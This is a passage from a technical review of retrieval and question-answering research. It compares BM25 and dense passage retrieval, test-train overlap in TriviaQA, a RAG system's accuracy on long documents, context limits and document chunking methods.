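
The learned retriever did better than BM25 on the three datasets whose askers were looking for information and worse on the two whose askers already knew the answer. Lee and colleagues argue that people who know the answer put hints in the question. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and adds that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which gives BM25 several rare words to match. A Google user's question about what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for gives it much less to match. SQuAD's workers also had the paragraph in front of them, so their questions share even more words with the evidence. MS MARCO was not in this comparison, but its queries come from people seeking information, like those in the first three rows.

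The other objection to SQuAD is that all its questions come from 536 articles. A learned retriever can pick up which articles tend to contain answers, which is useless for questions about other articles. The scores fit this explanation. For development, Lee and colleagues held out a random tenth of the training questions, so the development and training questions came from the same articles, while the test questions came from different ones. The learned retriever's score fell from 26.5 on the development questions to 20.2 on the test questions, while BM25's rose from 28.1 to 33.2.

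The researchers therefore advised others to stop using SQuAD to train and evaluate open-domain systems with learned retrieval. Neither objection applies when SQuAD is used to test reading comprehension, where the system is given the paragraph.

### Dense passage retrieval and the 100-word passage

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known learned retriever of this period, dense passage retrieval (DPR), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They removed tables and lists from English Wikipedia as of December 20, 2018, split the articles into 21,015,324 non-overlapping passages of 100 words, and put the article's title at the start of each passage. Many later papers use the same collection.

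DPR has two encoders, both based on the language model BERT. One turns a question into a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for a passage. The similarity score is the dot product of the two lists:

similarity = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₇₆₈p₇₆₈

Because the passage encoder doesn't take the question as input, it can process the whole collection in advance. This took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors. Building the search index took another 8.5 hours, compared with about half an hour for BM25's index. Once its index was ready, DPR could process 995 queries per second.

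In training, each question comes with one passage that contains the answer and many that should rank lower. The program adjusts both encoders to increase this quantity:

e^(similarity to the right passage) / sum of e^(similarity) over the right and wrong passages

Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) trains on both right and wrong passages for each question. Most of the wrong ones are the right passages for the other 127 questions in the training batch, so using them takes little extra computation. DPR also uses one passage per question that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. On Natural Questions, adding these harder passages raised recall at 20 from 73.0% to 78.0%.

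Like other embedding methods, DPR can match different wordings of the same idea but can miss rare names. In one of the paper's examples, it can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that mentions the "villain Sauron". In another, it misses the name "Thoros of Myr", from *Game of Thrones*, which BM25 matches.

Karpukhin and colleagues reported that DPR beat BM25 on every dataset in the table above except SQuAD. Then Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, rebuilt the experiment with their own software and the original trained encoders. Their DPR results were nearly identical, but BM25 did better than the original paper had reported on all five datasets. The table gives recall at 20, counting a passage as relevant if it contains an accepted answer:

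| Retriever | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, in Karpukhin and colleagues | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| BM25, in Ma and colleagues | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| DPR trained on that dataset alone, in Karpukhin and colleagues | 79.4% | 63.2% |
| DPR trained on the four datasets other than SQuAD, in Ma and colleagues | 78.9% | 52.0% |
| BM25 and DPR combined, in Ma and colleagues | 82.6% | 75.1% |

With the higher BM25 figure, DPR's lead on TriviaQA shrinks from about 12 points to 2.5. Karpukhin and colleagues reported that they had tuned BM25's two settings, though poor tuning is still one possible explanation for their lower BM25 figure. Ma and colleagues could not find the cause of the difference because the original BM25 code was not public.

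The correction also changes which retriever's passages lead to better answers on TriviaQA. In the original paper, a reader scored 56.8 EM with DPR's passages and 52.4 with BM25's. In the replication, it scored 57.5 with DPR's and 58.8 with BM25's, although DPR found the answer string slightly more often.

The new figures support the argument about what askers know. DPR leads BM25 by 16.6 points on Natural Questions, 12.6 on WebQuestions and 8.1 on CuratedTREC, but by only 2.5 on TriviaQA, and it trails by 19.1 on SQuAD. The SQuAD gap is partly because DPR was not trained on SQuAD for this comparison, but DPR trails BM25 on SQuAD even with that training.

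However, embeddings can learn to match words. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural retriever to imitate BM25's rankings, using millions of Wikipedia sentences as training queries, and concatenated its embeddings with DPR's. The combination's recall at 20 was 82.6% on TriviaQA and 73.0% on SQuAD, close to that of DPR combined with BM25 itself. DPR's trouble with rare names therefore seems to come more from its training than from a basic limit of embeddings.

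### TriviaQA without its long documents

Lee et al. and Karpukhin et al. both discarded the documents that Joshi et al. had collected for TriviaQA. To train DPR, Karpukhin et al. instead paired each question with the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained its answer. They dropped a question if none of the top 100 passages contained the answer, which left 60,413 of 78,785 training questions. This is again distant supervision, but with 100-word passages instead of whole documents.

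A TriviaQA score from this set-up therefore does not measure how well a system handles long documents. Systems search the same passages for SQuAD and TriviaQA questions, so a difference between the two scores must come from something other than document length, such as the wording of the questions, the number of accepted answers or the training data.

A system may still process a lot of text for each question. Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a 2020 system, gives its language model 100 retrieved passages, or about 10,000 words if each passage has 100. That is more than three times the average length of a TriviaQA document. But the developers chose the number of passages, and they would use the same number for a SQuAD question. The passages are also short extracts, often from different articles, so the model does not have to follow one long document.

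Having to search Wikipedia instead of being given the text seems to lower scores much less on TriviaQA than on SQuAD. FiD scored 67.6 EM on TriviaQA by searching Wikipedia, not far below the 72.1 that Cheng's 2020 system scored with the supplied articles. On SQuAD, the best open-domain score that Karpukhin and colleagues list is 56.5, and by then systems given the paragraph had already passed the human score. The TriviaQA comparison is rough because the two systems answered different sets of questions. Still, a smaller drop on TriviaQA is plausible, since quiz writers intend their questions to make sense on their own.

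### Test questions that also occur in the training set

Open-domain papers usually train on part of TriviaQA's unfiltered training set and test on its 11,313 development questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked how much the two sets overlap.

"Question and Answer Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets" reports that 71.7% of TriviaQA's test questions have an answer that also occurs in the training set. This overlap is not necessarily a flaw, because two unrelated questions can both have the answer "David Bowie". TriviaQA's long alias lists also make matches more likely.

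Repeated questions are a bigger problem. For each of 1,000 test questions, annotators looked at up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found a match for 33.6% of the TriviaQA questions. One test question asks which river Norwich is on, and a training question asks which river the English city of Norwich lies on. The answer to both is the Wensum. Other pairs are harder to recognize. A test question about who painted *Boy with a Pipe* mentions its record price in 2004, while the training question gives the painting's French title and the year its artist, Picasso, died.

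Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on three groups of TriviaQA questions:

| System | EM, all questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 67.6 | 87.5 | 66.9 | 42.8 |
| DPR with a reader | 57.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

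The last system finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It reads no documents, yet it beats BART, a language model trained to answer from memory. BART gets almost nothing right when the answer is new, so its overall score mostly reflects answers from its training data.

FiD loses about 25 points on questions with no overlap, but repetition may not account for the whole drop. Those questions exclude common answers such as countries and famous people, so they are probably harder for other reasons too. A more cautious estimate removes only the repeated questions, which contribute about 0.336 × 87.5 = 29.4 points to FiD's score. The remaining 38.2 points come from 66.4% of the questions, so FiD scores 38.2 / 0.664, or about 58 EM, on those. By this estimate, repeated questions raised the score by roughly 10 points.

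### TriviaQA results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use Wikipedia from 2018. *From Retrieval to Generation* (Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) searched the same collection of 21 million 100-word passages. With its best retriever, a version of DPR with extra pretraining, the first passage contained the answer for 61.6% of TriviaQA questions, and at least one of the first 20 did for 81.9%. Increasing the number of passages to 100 raised this by less than five points, to 86.6%.

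The researchers also tried replacing search with text that a language model wrote in response to the question. The first generated text contained the answer for 69.4% of TriviaQA questions, more than any retriever's first passage. On Natural Questions, the best retriever did better than generated text, 50.2% to 45.8%. When Llama 3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions without further training, it scored 48.7 EM with generated text and between 30.7 and 45.7 with retrieved passages, depending on the retriever. Language models can evidently produce many TriviaQA answers without search, whether because the facts are well known or because the questions were in their training data. The highest score in the paper, 75.7 EM, came from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that the researchers trained on both retrieved and generated text, so it reflects what another model had learned as well as what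 search found.

Other recent systems let the model search several times. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only when their answer exactly matched a reference answer.

Researchers still use this set-up in 2026. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) describes a version that trains on two other datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and uses TriviaQA only for testing. The overlap that Lewis and colleagues found within TriviaQA matters less here, although the underlying language model may already have been trained on the questions. In *Model What Matters* (2026), each search returns three documents and the model has five turns, one of which it needs for its answer, so it can retrieve at most 12 documents. If these are the usual 100-word passages, they total about 1,200 words, less than half the average length of one original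 TriviaQA document.

In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained a search model together with a second model that reranks the results. They report token F1 for systems based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the scores do not show what the strongest current models can do. PopQA, in the last column, is another set of questions about single facts.

| System | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
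|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.504 | 0.279 | 0.215 |
| One search | 0.689 | 0.420 | 0.387 |
| Search-R1 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.539 |
| Repeated search, no reranking | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.508 |
| CoSearch | 0.747 | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Repeated search, ideal reranking | 0.764 | 0.680 | 0.684 |

For the last row, the researchers used the reference answers to move retrieved documents containing the answer to the top. This raised F1 by 0.176 on PopQA and 0.116 on Natural Questions, but by only 0.036 on TriviaQA. The model also had the highest TriviaQA score without any search. For this model, TriviaQA is therefore a less sensitive test of reranking than the other two. Better search could raise scores further, because reranking cannot help when the retriever has missed every document that contains the answer.

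## One retrieval system tested on all three datasets

In 2024, Veturi and colleagues ran one RAG system on samples of SQuAD, MS MARCO and TriviaQA. They kept TriviaQA's long documents in the test, which is necessary to find out whether those documents cause problems. The system did far worse on TriviaQA, and they linked this to document length. Their figures partly fit that explanation, but they also fit several others.

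### The system

Most of the team worked at The Home Depot, an American retailer, on a tool that suggests replies for customer service agents. The company's help articles average only 134 words. Testing on the three public datasets was a side experiment, and the paper describes the datasets as posing a "comparable level" of challenge.

The paper doesn't mention splitting documents, so the team apparently indexed each one whole, whether it was an MS MARCO passage of 59 words or a TriviaQA document of more than 4,000. They compared three embedding models: the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), the SBERT model all-mpnet-base-v2, and Google's textembedding-gecko@001. They also compared ScaNN and HNSW, which quickly find the document embeddings closest to a question's embedding.

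The system passed the retrieved documents to text-bison@001, a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. It instructed the model to answer in fewer than ten words, using only the documents, or to give a fixed phrase if they did not contain an answer. GPT-3.5 then compared each answer with the reference and labeled it correct, incorrect or unsure. The paper calls the share of incorrect answers the "hallucination rate", but this includes answers that the model copied faithfully from the wrong document.

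In a separate run without any search, the team gave the model the document that the dataset pairs with each question.

| Dataset | Text supplied | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Paired document | 98.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| SQuAD | One retrieved document | 84.7% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| SQuAD | Three retrieved documents | 91.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| MS MARCO | Paired document | 92.1% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
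| MS MARCO | One retrieved document | 89.1% | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| MS MARCO | Three retrieved documents | 89.9% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| TriviaQA | Paired document | 64.0% | 22.9% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | One retrieved document | 58.5% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| TriviaQA | Three retrieved documents | 25.1% | 67.4% | 7.5% |

Going from one document to three raised accuracy on SQuAD, made little difference on MS MARCO and cut accuracy on TriviaQA by more than half. Veturi and colleagues observe that accuracy was lowest on the dataset with the longest documents. Three datasets are weak evidence for a trend, though, and the two with short documents don't follow it consistently. SQuAD's paragraphs are longer than MS MARCO's passages, yet accuracy was higher on SQuAD in two of the three settings.

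### Whether the search was at fault

A retriever might struggle with long documents, since a single embedding has to represent everything in them. The recall figures do not show this consistently. These are for ScaNN, which the team also used in the accuracy tests:

| Embedding model | Recall at | SQuAD | MS MARCO | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE | 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| USE | 3 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
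| SBERT | 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| SBERT | 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| textembedding-gecko@001 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| textembedding-gecko@001 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The retriever ranked the right document first slightly more often on TriviaQA than on SQuAD when it used SBERT, but much less often when it used Google's model. The comparison slightly favored TriviaQA because its sample contained fewer documents to search.

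The paper doesn't specify which of the three embedding models produced the accuracy figures, but the search can't be the main problem with any of them. Recall on TriviaQA rises by at least 0.16 when the system retrieves three documents instead of one, so the right document was in the input more often even as accuracy fell from 58.5% to 25.1%.

In the run without search, giving the model the paired document instead of one retrieved document raised accuracy by only 5.5 points on TriviaQA, compared with 13.4 points on SQuAD. This is further evidence that most of the loss on TriviaQA happened after the model had received the right document.

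Accuracy can exceed recall in this experiment. With one document, the system answered 84.7% of the SQuAD questions correctly, although the best retriever found the paired paragraph for only 72%. Another paragraph from the same article may have contained the answer, or the answer may have come from the model's training.

### How much text the models could take in

All the models except USE had input limits that a TriviaQA document could exceed. According to Google Cloud's *Text embeddings API*, textembedding-gecko@001 accepts 3,072 tokens, and the service cuts off longer texts by default. SBERT processes only the first 384 word pieces, as Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers confirmed in the Hugging Face discussion *max model size / max seq length*. That is about 300 words, or 7% of an average TriviaQA document in the sample.

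SBERT nevertheless had the best recall on TriviaQA. An article or web page usually names its subject near the beginning, so the opening text may be enough to match the clues in a trivia question. USE has no hard limit on input length, but TensorFlow's guide warns that longer texts give more "diluted" embeddings. USE had the lowest recall on TriviaQA, but also on the two datasets with short documents, so dilution may not be the reason.

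The language model's input limit matters more. Google's developer guide, *PaLM 2 models*, gives a limit of 8,196 tokens for text-bison-001, while Willison's (2023) blog post about the models, *Google Cloud*, gives 8,192. Google estimates that 100 PaLM 2 tokens correspond to 60–80 English words.

Veturi and colleagues' document lengths seem to be counted in units closer to words than to model tokens. If so, an average TriviaQA document is 5,400–7,200 tokens long, and three total 16,200–21,600. Even if the figures are in model tokens, three documents total about 13,000. Either way, one average document fits but three do not. Three SQuAD paragraphs need fewer than 500 tokens.

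The system may have cut off the text that contained the answers, but this is an inference. The paper doesn't say how the system handled over-long inputs, and it lists context length among the issues it did not study. Google's service may not have cut over-long inputs itself. In *Context size*, a thread on a Google Cloud forum, AnilSomani reported getting an error after pasting in a long text, and the error went away once the text was shorter. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its safety classifiers do not run on over-long inputs, which could lead to poor performance. This implies that the model processes at least some of them.

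The simplest kind of truncation would not produce such a large drop. If the software put the best match first and cut everything past the limit, most of the first document would remain, and accuracy should have stayed near the 58.5% that the system scored with one document.

A cut could do more damage by removing part of the prompt. The published prompt starts with the instructions, followed by the question, the documents and a cue to answer. Without the cue at the end, the model might continue the article instead of answering, and a cut at the beginning would remove the question and the instruction to abstain. Either could explain why wrong answers rose to 67.4% while abstentions became rarer. The service may also have returned errors that the judge marked as wrong answers. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these happened, but the team could find out from its logs.

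### Asking for quotations first

Another experiment suggests that the model struggled with TriviaQA's documents even when it had received the evidence. The team again supplied the paired document but asked the model to copy any relevant passages word for word before answering. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 64.0% to 86.3%, and wrong answers fell from 22.9% to 6.5%.

The model had to find the quotations in the same document, under the same input limit, so any evidence the limit cut off would have been missing in both runs. Truncation therefore can't easily explain the 22 points the model regained, unless many of the extra answers came from memory.

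Asking for quotations lowered accuracy on short texts, from 98.1% to 94.6% on SQuAD and by about 3% relative to the ordinary prompt on the retailer's own questions. We would expect this if quoting helps by shortening a long text, though TriviaQA differs from the other datasets in more than length.

Another difference was that the ordinary prompt placed the question before the document, whereas the quotation prompt placed it afterwards, immediately before the model had to respond. This could matter a good deal when the document is several thousand words long.

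A second method, chain of verification, shows that asking for quotations is not enough. The model had to copy quotations, answer from them and list points to check in one response. It then received the whole document again and revised its answer. This method scored 63.8% on TriviaQA, no better than the ordinary prompt. The question came before the document, and the model never answered from a short input. The paper doesn't print the answering step of the more successful method, so we can't tell whether that step used only the quotations.

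### Other differences between the datasets

The 34-point gap between SQuAD and TriviaQA with paired documents also reflects differences other than length. The largest is probably that about a fifth of TriviaQA's questions have documents that do not support the answer. A model that follows its instructions should abstain on these questions, which lowers its accuracy. Abstentions made up 13.2% of the TriviaQA results and less than 1% of the SQuAD results.

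The score of 86.3% is higher than the share of questions with supporting documents, so some correct answers must have come from memory, guessing or a lenient judge. Veturi and colleagues did not test text-bison without documents, but other models of the period remembered a great deal of trivia. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, put 1,938 TriviaQA questions to several systems and marked the answers by hand:

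| System | Text supplied | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | None | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | None | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | None | 90.2% |
| FiD with DPR | 100 retrieved passages | 81.5% |

Text-bison scored 64.0% with the right document and the ordinary prompt, and 86.3% with the quotation prompt. Without documents, all three language models beat the first score, but only GPT-4 beat the second. The samples and the marking differ, and text-bison may have known less than the other models. But if it knew nearly as much as ChatGPT-3.5, then the long documents, or the instruction to use nothing else, made it worse at questions it could otherwise have answered. A score of 25.1% would be especially odd for such a model, and looks more like a malfunction than ordinary difficulty with reading.

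The judge also adds some uncertainty. Veturi and colleagues cite 98% agreement with people, but that figure comes from *Head-to-Tail* (2023), whose researchers checked 840 answers to questions on films, books, academic publications and general facts, not answers from this experiment. Wang and colleagues used another GPT-3.5 model to judge TriviaQA answers. They print two different sets of human scores, and the judge's scores were within about six points of both for four of the five systems. For Bing Chat, which gave long answers, the judge's scores were 12 or 17 points lower than the human scores, depending on the set. Since text-bison had to answer in fewer than ten words, its scores are more likely to be off by a few points than by 34.

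Another problem with the judging is that the judge was instructed to label "Sorry, I don't know" as unsure, but text-bison was instructed to return "NOANSWERFOUND". If the judge sometimes labeled that phrase incorrect, the first table counts some abstentions as wrong answers.

TriviaQA's questions also more often require the reader to combine information from several sentences, so the paper's assumption that the datasets are comparable is hard to accept even for documents of equal length.

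Both figures come from the same questions and the same judge, so none of these differences can explain the fall from 58.5% to 25.1%. The fall is good evidence that adding long documents harmed this system, but we can't tell from it whether the harm came from exceeding the input limit, distracting text or length itself.

### An experiment that would isolate length

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) show how to separate these causes. They took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question, leaving both unchanged. They used essays in one version and blank space in another. In a third, they masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not attend to them.

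Length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Mistral 7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 5 points with 7,500 masked tokens and by 27 points with essays extending the input to a similar length, so distraction accounted for most of the loss. Accuracy could fall even when a model found the evidence. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

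Du and colleagues also tried a method similar to Veturi's quotation prompt. The model first recited the relevant evidence, then answered in a fresh prompt without the long text. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. This result makes it more plausible that text-bison gained from a shorter input, though it comes from mathematics problems rather than trivia questions.

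To apply this design to TriviaQA, a tester could start with questions whose documents a person has confirmed and mark the sentences that support each answer. The model would first receive only those sentences, then passages of 500, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens from the original document that contain them. The prompt, the judge and the position of the question would stay the same, and every input would have to fit within the model's limit. Versions with blank filler would separate the effect of length from that of distracting text, and a run with no text would measure how well the model answers from memory.

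The tester would then do the same with SQuAD, surrounding each paragraph with more of its Wikipedia article. If length explains the gap between the datasets, their scores should be close at equal lengths and fall together as the text grows. If TriviaQA scores are lower even when the model is given only the supporting sentences, the questions or the reference answers must explain the difference.

### How far newer models have changed the picture

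Google was already phasing out text-bison when Veturi and colleagues presented their work in October 2024. Google Cloud had scheduled a feature of its chatbot builder, Dialogflow, to switch from text-bison to Gemini 1.0 Pro that June. Google has since discontinued text-bison, according to a reply to simo152 in *Vertex AI* on Google's developer forum.

Three average TriviaQA documents now fit easily in a language model's context window. They would have fitted even in the 32,000-token window of the upgraded PaLM model that Google Cloud announced in *Vertex AI extends enterprise-ready generative AI development with new models, tooling*. They would take up about 2% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's documented window of a million tokens. A user complains in *Gemini-3.5-Flash “The input token count (N) exceeds…”* that the service sometimes rejects inputs above 32,768 tokens, but the three documents would fit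 within that limit too.

Newer models also lose less accuracy as inputs grow. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two question-answering tasks. As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on one task and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the other. The 25.1% in Veturi's experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a current system would score on TriviaQA.

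The three embedding models that Google Cloud lists as supported, however, accept only 2,048 tokens, a third less than textembedding-gecko@001 did. Unless a system splits its documents first, these models would index only about the first third of an average TriviaQA document.

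## Splitting long documents or reading them whole

A system that reads only part of a long document may miss the answer, but reading the whole document adds irrelevant text. Joshi's team gave BiDAF the first 800 words of each TriviaQA document. Later researchers looked for better ways to choose which parts to read, then built models that could process the whole text.

### Comparing answers from separate paragraphs

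Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, began by improving how text is chosen. Their program merges a document's short paragraphs into pieces of up to 400 tokens and picks the piece whose words best match the question. It gives more weight to words that are rare within the document, not in the language as a whole. In a question about the largest living subspecies of the tiger, "tiger" counts for little because it appears throughout the article, while "largest" counts for more.

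A single pick can be wrong, so another approach is to run the reader on several paragraphs and keep the answer with the highest confidence score. DrQA did this. The trouble is that scores from different paragraphs may not be comparable. A reader gives each candidate answer a score, and training converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all candidates in the paragraph

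If a paragraph has two candidates, the right answer with a score of 3 and a wrong one with a score of 1, the right answer's probability is 0.88. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change that probability. Training depends only on the probability, so scores from different paragraphs may not be on the same scale. If the system picks the highest score across paragraphs, it would choose a wrong answer from a useless paragraph whose candidates score 5 and 4.

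Training also usually uses only paragraphs that contain the answer, so the reader never learns to give low scores to everything in a paragraph. In one of Clark and Gardner's examples, the question is who Warsz was. One paragraph describes him as a nobleman, but the reader gave a higher score to "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw.

Shared normalization fixes both problems. In training, the program samples several paragraphs from the same document, including some without the answer, and sums the formula's denominator over all of them. In the example above, the right answer's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.09 because the denominator now includes the useless paragraph's scores. Training therefore lowers those scores. The reader still processes each paragraph separately, so it doesn't need a longer input.

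On the web version of TriviaQA, the final system scored 71.3 F1 on the test set, compared with 56.7 for the best earlier system. The paper also reports results for several stages of its development:

| System, on TriviaQA web | EM |
|---|---|
| BiDAF, as Joshi and colleagues trained it | 41.1 |
| BiDAF, retrained by Clark and Gardner | 50.2 |
| With the best-matching paragraph and a new training rule | 57.2 |
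| With an improved reader | 61.1 |
| With several paragraphs and shared normalization | 66.0 |

The largest gain, nine points, probably came from using all the training data, since Joshi's team had used only part of it. The new training rule scores the model on the total probability it assigns to all occurrences of the answer string, so the model can favor the relevant ones. Reading several paragraphs with shared normalization added about five points, though the model in the last row also used larger paragraphs.

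Clark and Gardner then turned SQuAD into a long-document test by joining all the paragraphs from each article. A reader with ordinary training got worse when given more than two paragraphs. With shared normalization, the reader scored 64.1 EM on 15 paragraphs, compared with 71.2 when given only the correct one. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because 10% of 500 questions checked by hand, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", made no sense without their paragraph.

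They also ran this reader on the copies of the articles that Chen and colleagues used for DrQA. It scored 59.1 EM, about ten points more than DrQA, although the two readers scored nearly the same when given the right paragraph. This suggests that about half of the drop in DrQA's score from the right paragraph to the whole article came from its training rather than the article's length.

### Sliding windows and longer inputs

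Many reading models from 2018 onward used BERT, which takes at most 512 tokens. To read a longer document, developers slid a window of that size along the text and kept the answer with the highest confidence score. Gong, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent Chunking Mechanisms for Long-Text Machine Reading Comprehension*, found that on CoQA, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, F1 fell as the answer moved from the middle of a window towards its edge. When the answer was 96 tokens from the middle, more than half of the predicted answers were incomplete. This is one reason to let windows overlap.

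Moving the window in smaller steps did not help much and sometimes lowered scores. Gong and colleagues suspected that confidence scores from different windows were not comparable, the problem Clark and Gardner had described. They built a system that passes information from one window to the next and learns by trial and error where to read next. On TriviaQA's Wikipedia documents, the system could jump back 64 tokens or forward by up to 1,024.

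The TriviaQA documents averaged about 2,600 tokens, and the system read at most 1,536 tokens of each. It scored 62.9 F1, compared with 61.3 for BERT with an ordinary sliding window. The gain is small, but it shows that a system can skip a large part of these documents without losing accuracy.

Longformer, another model from 2020, was one of the first long-input readers tested on TriviaQA. In an ordinary transformer, every token attends to every other, so computation grows with the square of the input length. Longformer lets most tokens attend only to their neighbors, which made inputs of 4,096 tokens practical, enough to fit an average document by Gong's team's count.

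### How early the answer appears

TriviaQA's answers tend to appear early in a document. Clark and Gardner split web documents into pieces of up to 400 tokens. The first piece, usually a small part of the document, contained the answer string 83.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the best-matching piece.

Joshi and colleagues had reported almost the same share, 83.0%, for the first 800 words. It is odd that half as much text contained about as many answers. Clark and Gardner ignored differences in punctuation and articles when matching answers, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

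Neither figure shows how early the evidence appears. In the article on Lee Krasner, Jackson Pollock's name comes up thousands of words before the passage about their wedding. But a web page that a search engine returns for a trivia question is often about the answer itself, and probably names it and gives the main facts at the start. A system that silently cuts off the rest of each document can then do fairly well on TriviaQA, so a good score doesn't prove that it can use a whole document.

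### How large to make the chunks

Chunk size affects how precisely a retriever can find an answer. Bhat and colleagues, who stitched SQuAD's texts into documents of about 8,000 tokens, split each document into equal chunks without overlap. Using two embedding models, Stella and Snowflake, they checked whether the top-ranked chunk contained the answer. Documents in Natural Questions, the dataset of Google searches, were about 6,900 tokens long.

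| Chunk size in tokens | SQuAD, Stella | SQuAD, Snowflake | Natural Questions, Stella | Natural Questions, Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 60.9% | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| 128 | 61.6% | 60.0% | 22.2% | 20.4% |
| 256 | 56.6% | 53.9% | 32.3% | 26.3% |
| 512 | 49.8% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| 1,024 | 38.6% | 42.9% | 34.9% | 47.7% |

One passage in the paper says that recall on SQuAD rises slightly with larger chunks, but the paper's own results show a steep fall.

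Small chunks suit SQuAD and larger ones suit Natural Questions, even though their documents are about equally long. A SQuAD question usually matches a single sentence. Large chunks probably work less well for SQuAD because one embedding has to represent the whole chunk, and 1,024 tokens of the stitched SQuAD documents cover eight or nine paragraphs. Bhat and colleagues suggest that questions in Natural Questions need more of the surrounding text.

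Small chunks can also save space in the language model's input. With Stella, the top five 64-token chunks contained the SQuAD answer 87.4% of the time and totaled 320 tokens. The top five 1,024-token chunks contained it 71.1% of the time and totaled 5,120 tokens.

This experiment did not include TriviaQA, and it is hard to predict which pattern it would follow. Its answers are short facts, as in SQuAD, but its questions more often require information from several sentences.

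### The same chunking methods on SQuAD and TriviaQA

Śmigielski and colleagues tested both datasets with the same retriever, using whole articles for SQuAD. They compared simple fixed-size chunks with more elaborate methods. Recursive semantic chunking splits text where the topic changes, max-min chunking adds sentences to a chunk while they are similar enough, and GraphSeg uses a graph to group related sentences. DenseX uses a language model to rewrite the text as statements that each contain a single fact. The percentages below are the share of questions with at least one relevant chunk in the top five.

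| Method | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, joined into one document | Time to split TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 96.2% | 87.3% | 89.8% | under 1 second |
| Recursive semantic | 96.9% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 2.6 minutes |
| Max-min | 96.2% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 1.1 minutes |
| GraphSeg | 97.3% | 89.5% | failed | 5.2 hours |
| DenseX | 85.1% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 25.4 hours |

Every method did better on SQuAD than on TriviaQA, although the SQuAD documents were twice as long on average. If length were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite.

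The comparison has a serious weakness, though. The retriever had to search 100 documents for SQuAD, about 3 million characters in total, and 1,000 documents for TriviaQA, about 14 million characters. More text means more chunks that could be mistaken for the right one. The questions also differ between the two datasets.

The joined version of TriviaQA is more informative because the questions and the text stay the same. The researchers joined all 1,000 documents into one of 14 million characters, and most methods did slightly better than on the separate documents. This makes sense because once a program has split the text, the retriever searches nearly the same chunks whether they came from one document or a thousand.

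The slight improvement may come from how the researchers defined a relevant chunk. They counted a chunk if it overlapped the answer's location in the text, but TriviaQA doesn't mark locations, and the paper doesn't explain how the team found them. If a program searched for the answer string, any chunk containing it would count, whether or not it answered the question, and joining the documents would add matches from unrelated pages. This would fit the results with fixed-size chunks, where the share of relevant chunks found in the top ten fell from 64.9% to 34.2%, as expected if many more chunks counted as relevant. Loose matching would also make TriviaQA look easier than it is, so it can't explain why TriviaQA scored lower than SQuAD.

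The quality of the final answers doesn't depend on these labels. Śmigielski and colleagues gave the top five chunks to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and had it grade its own answers from 1 to 5. With fixed-size chunks, the average was 4.57 on SQuAD, 4.32 on TriviaQA and 4.26 on the joined TriviaQA document. Making the document a thousand times longer lowered the average by 0.06 points, much less than the 0.25-point difference between the two datasets.

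Elaborate chunking brought only modest gains. On TriviaQA, recursive semantic chunking found a relevant chunk for 4.5 percentage points more questions than fixed-size chunking did, but its answers scored only 0.05 points higher.

### Putting more text in the context window

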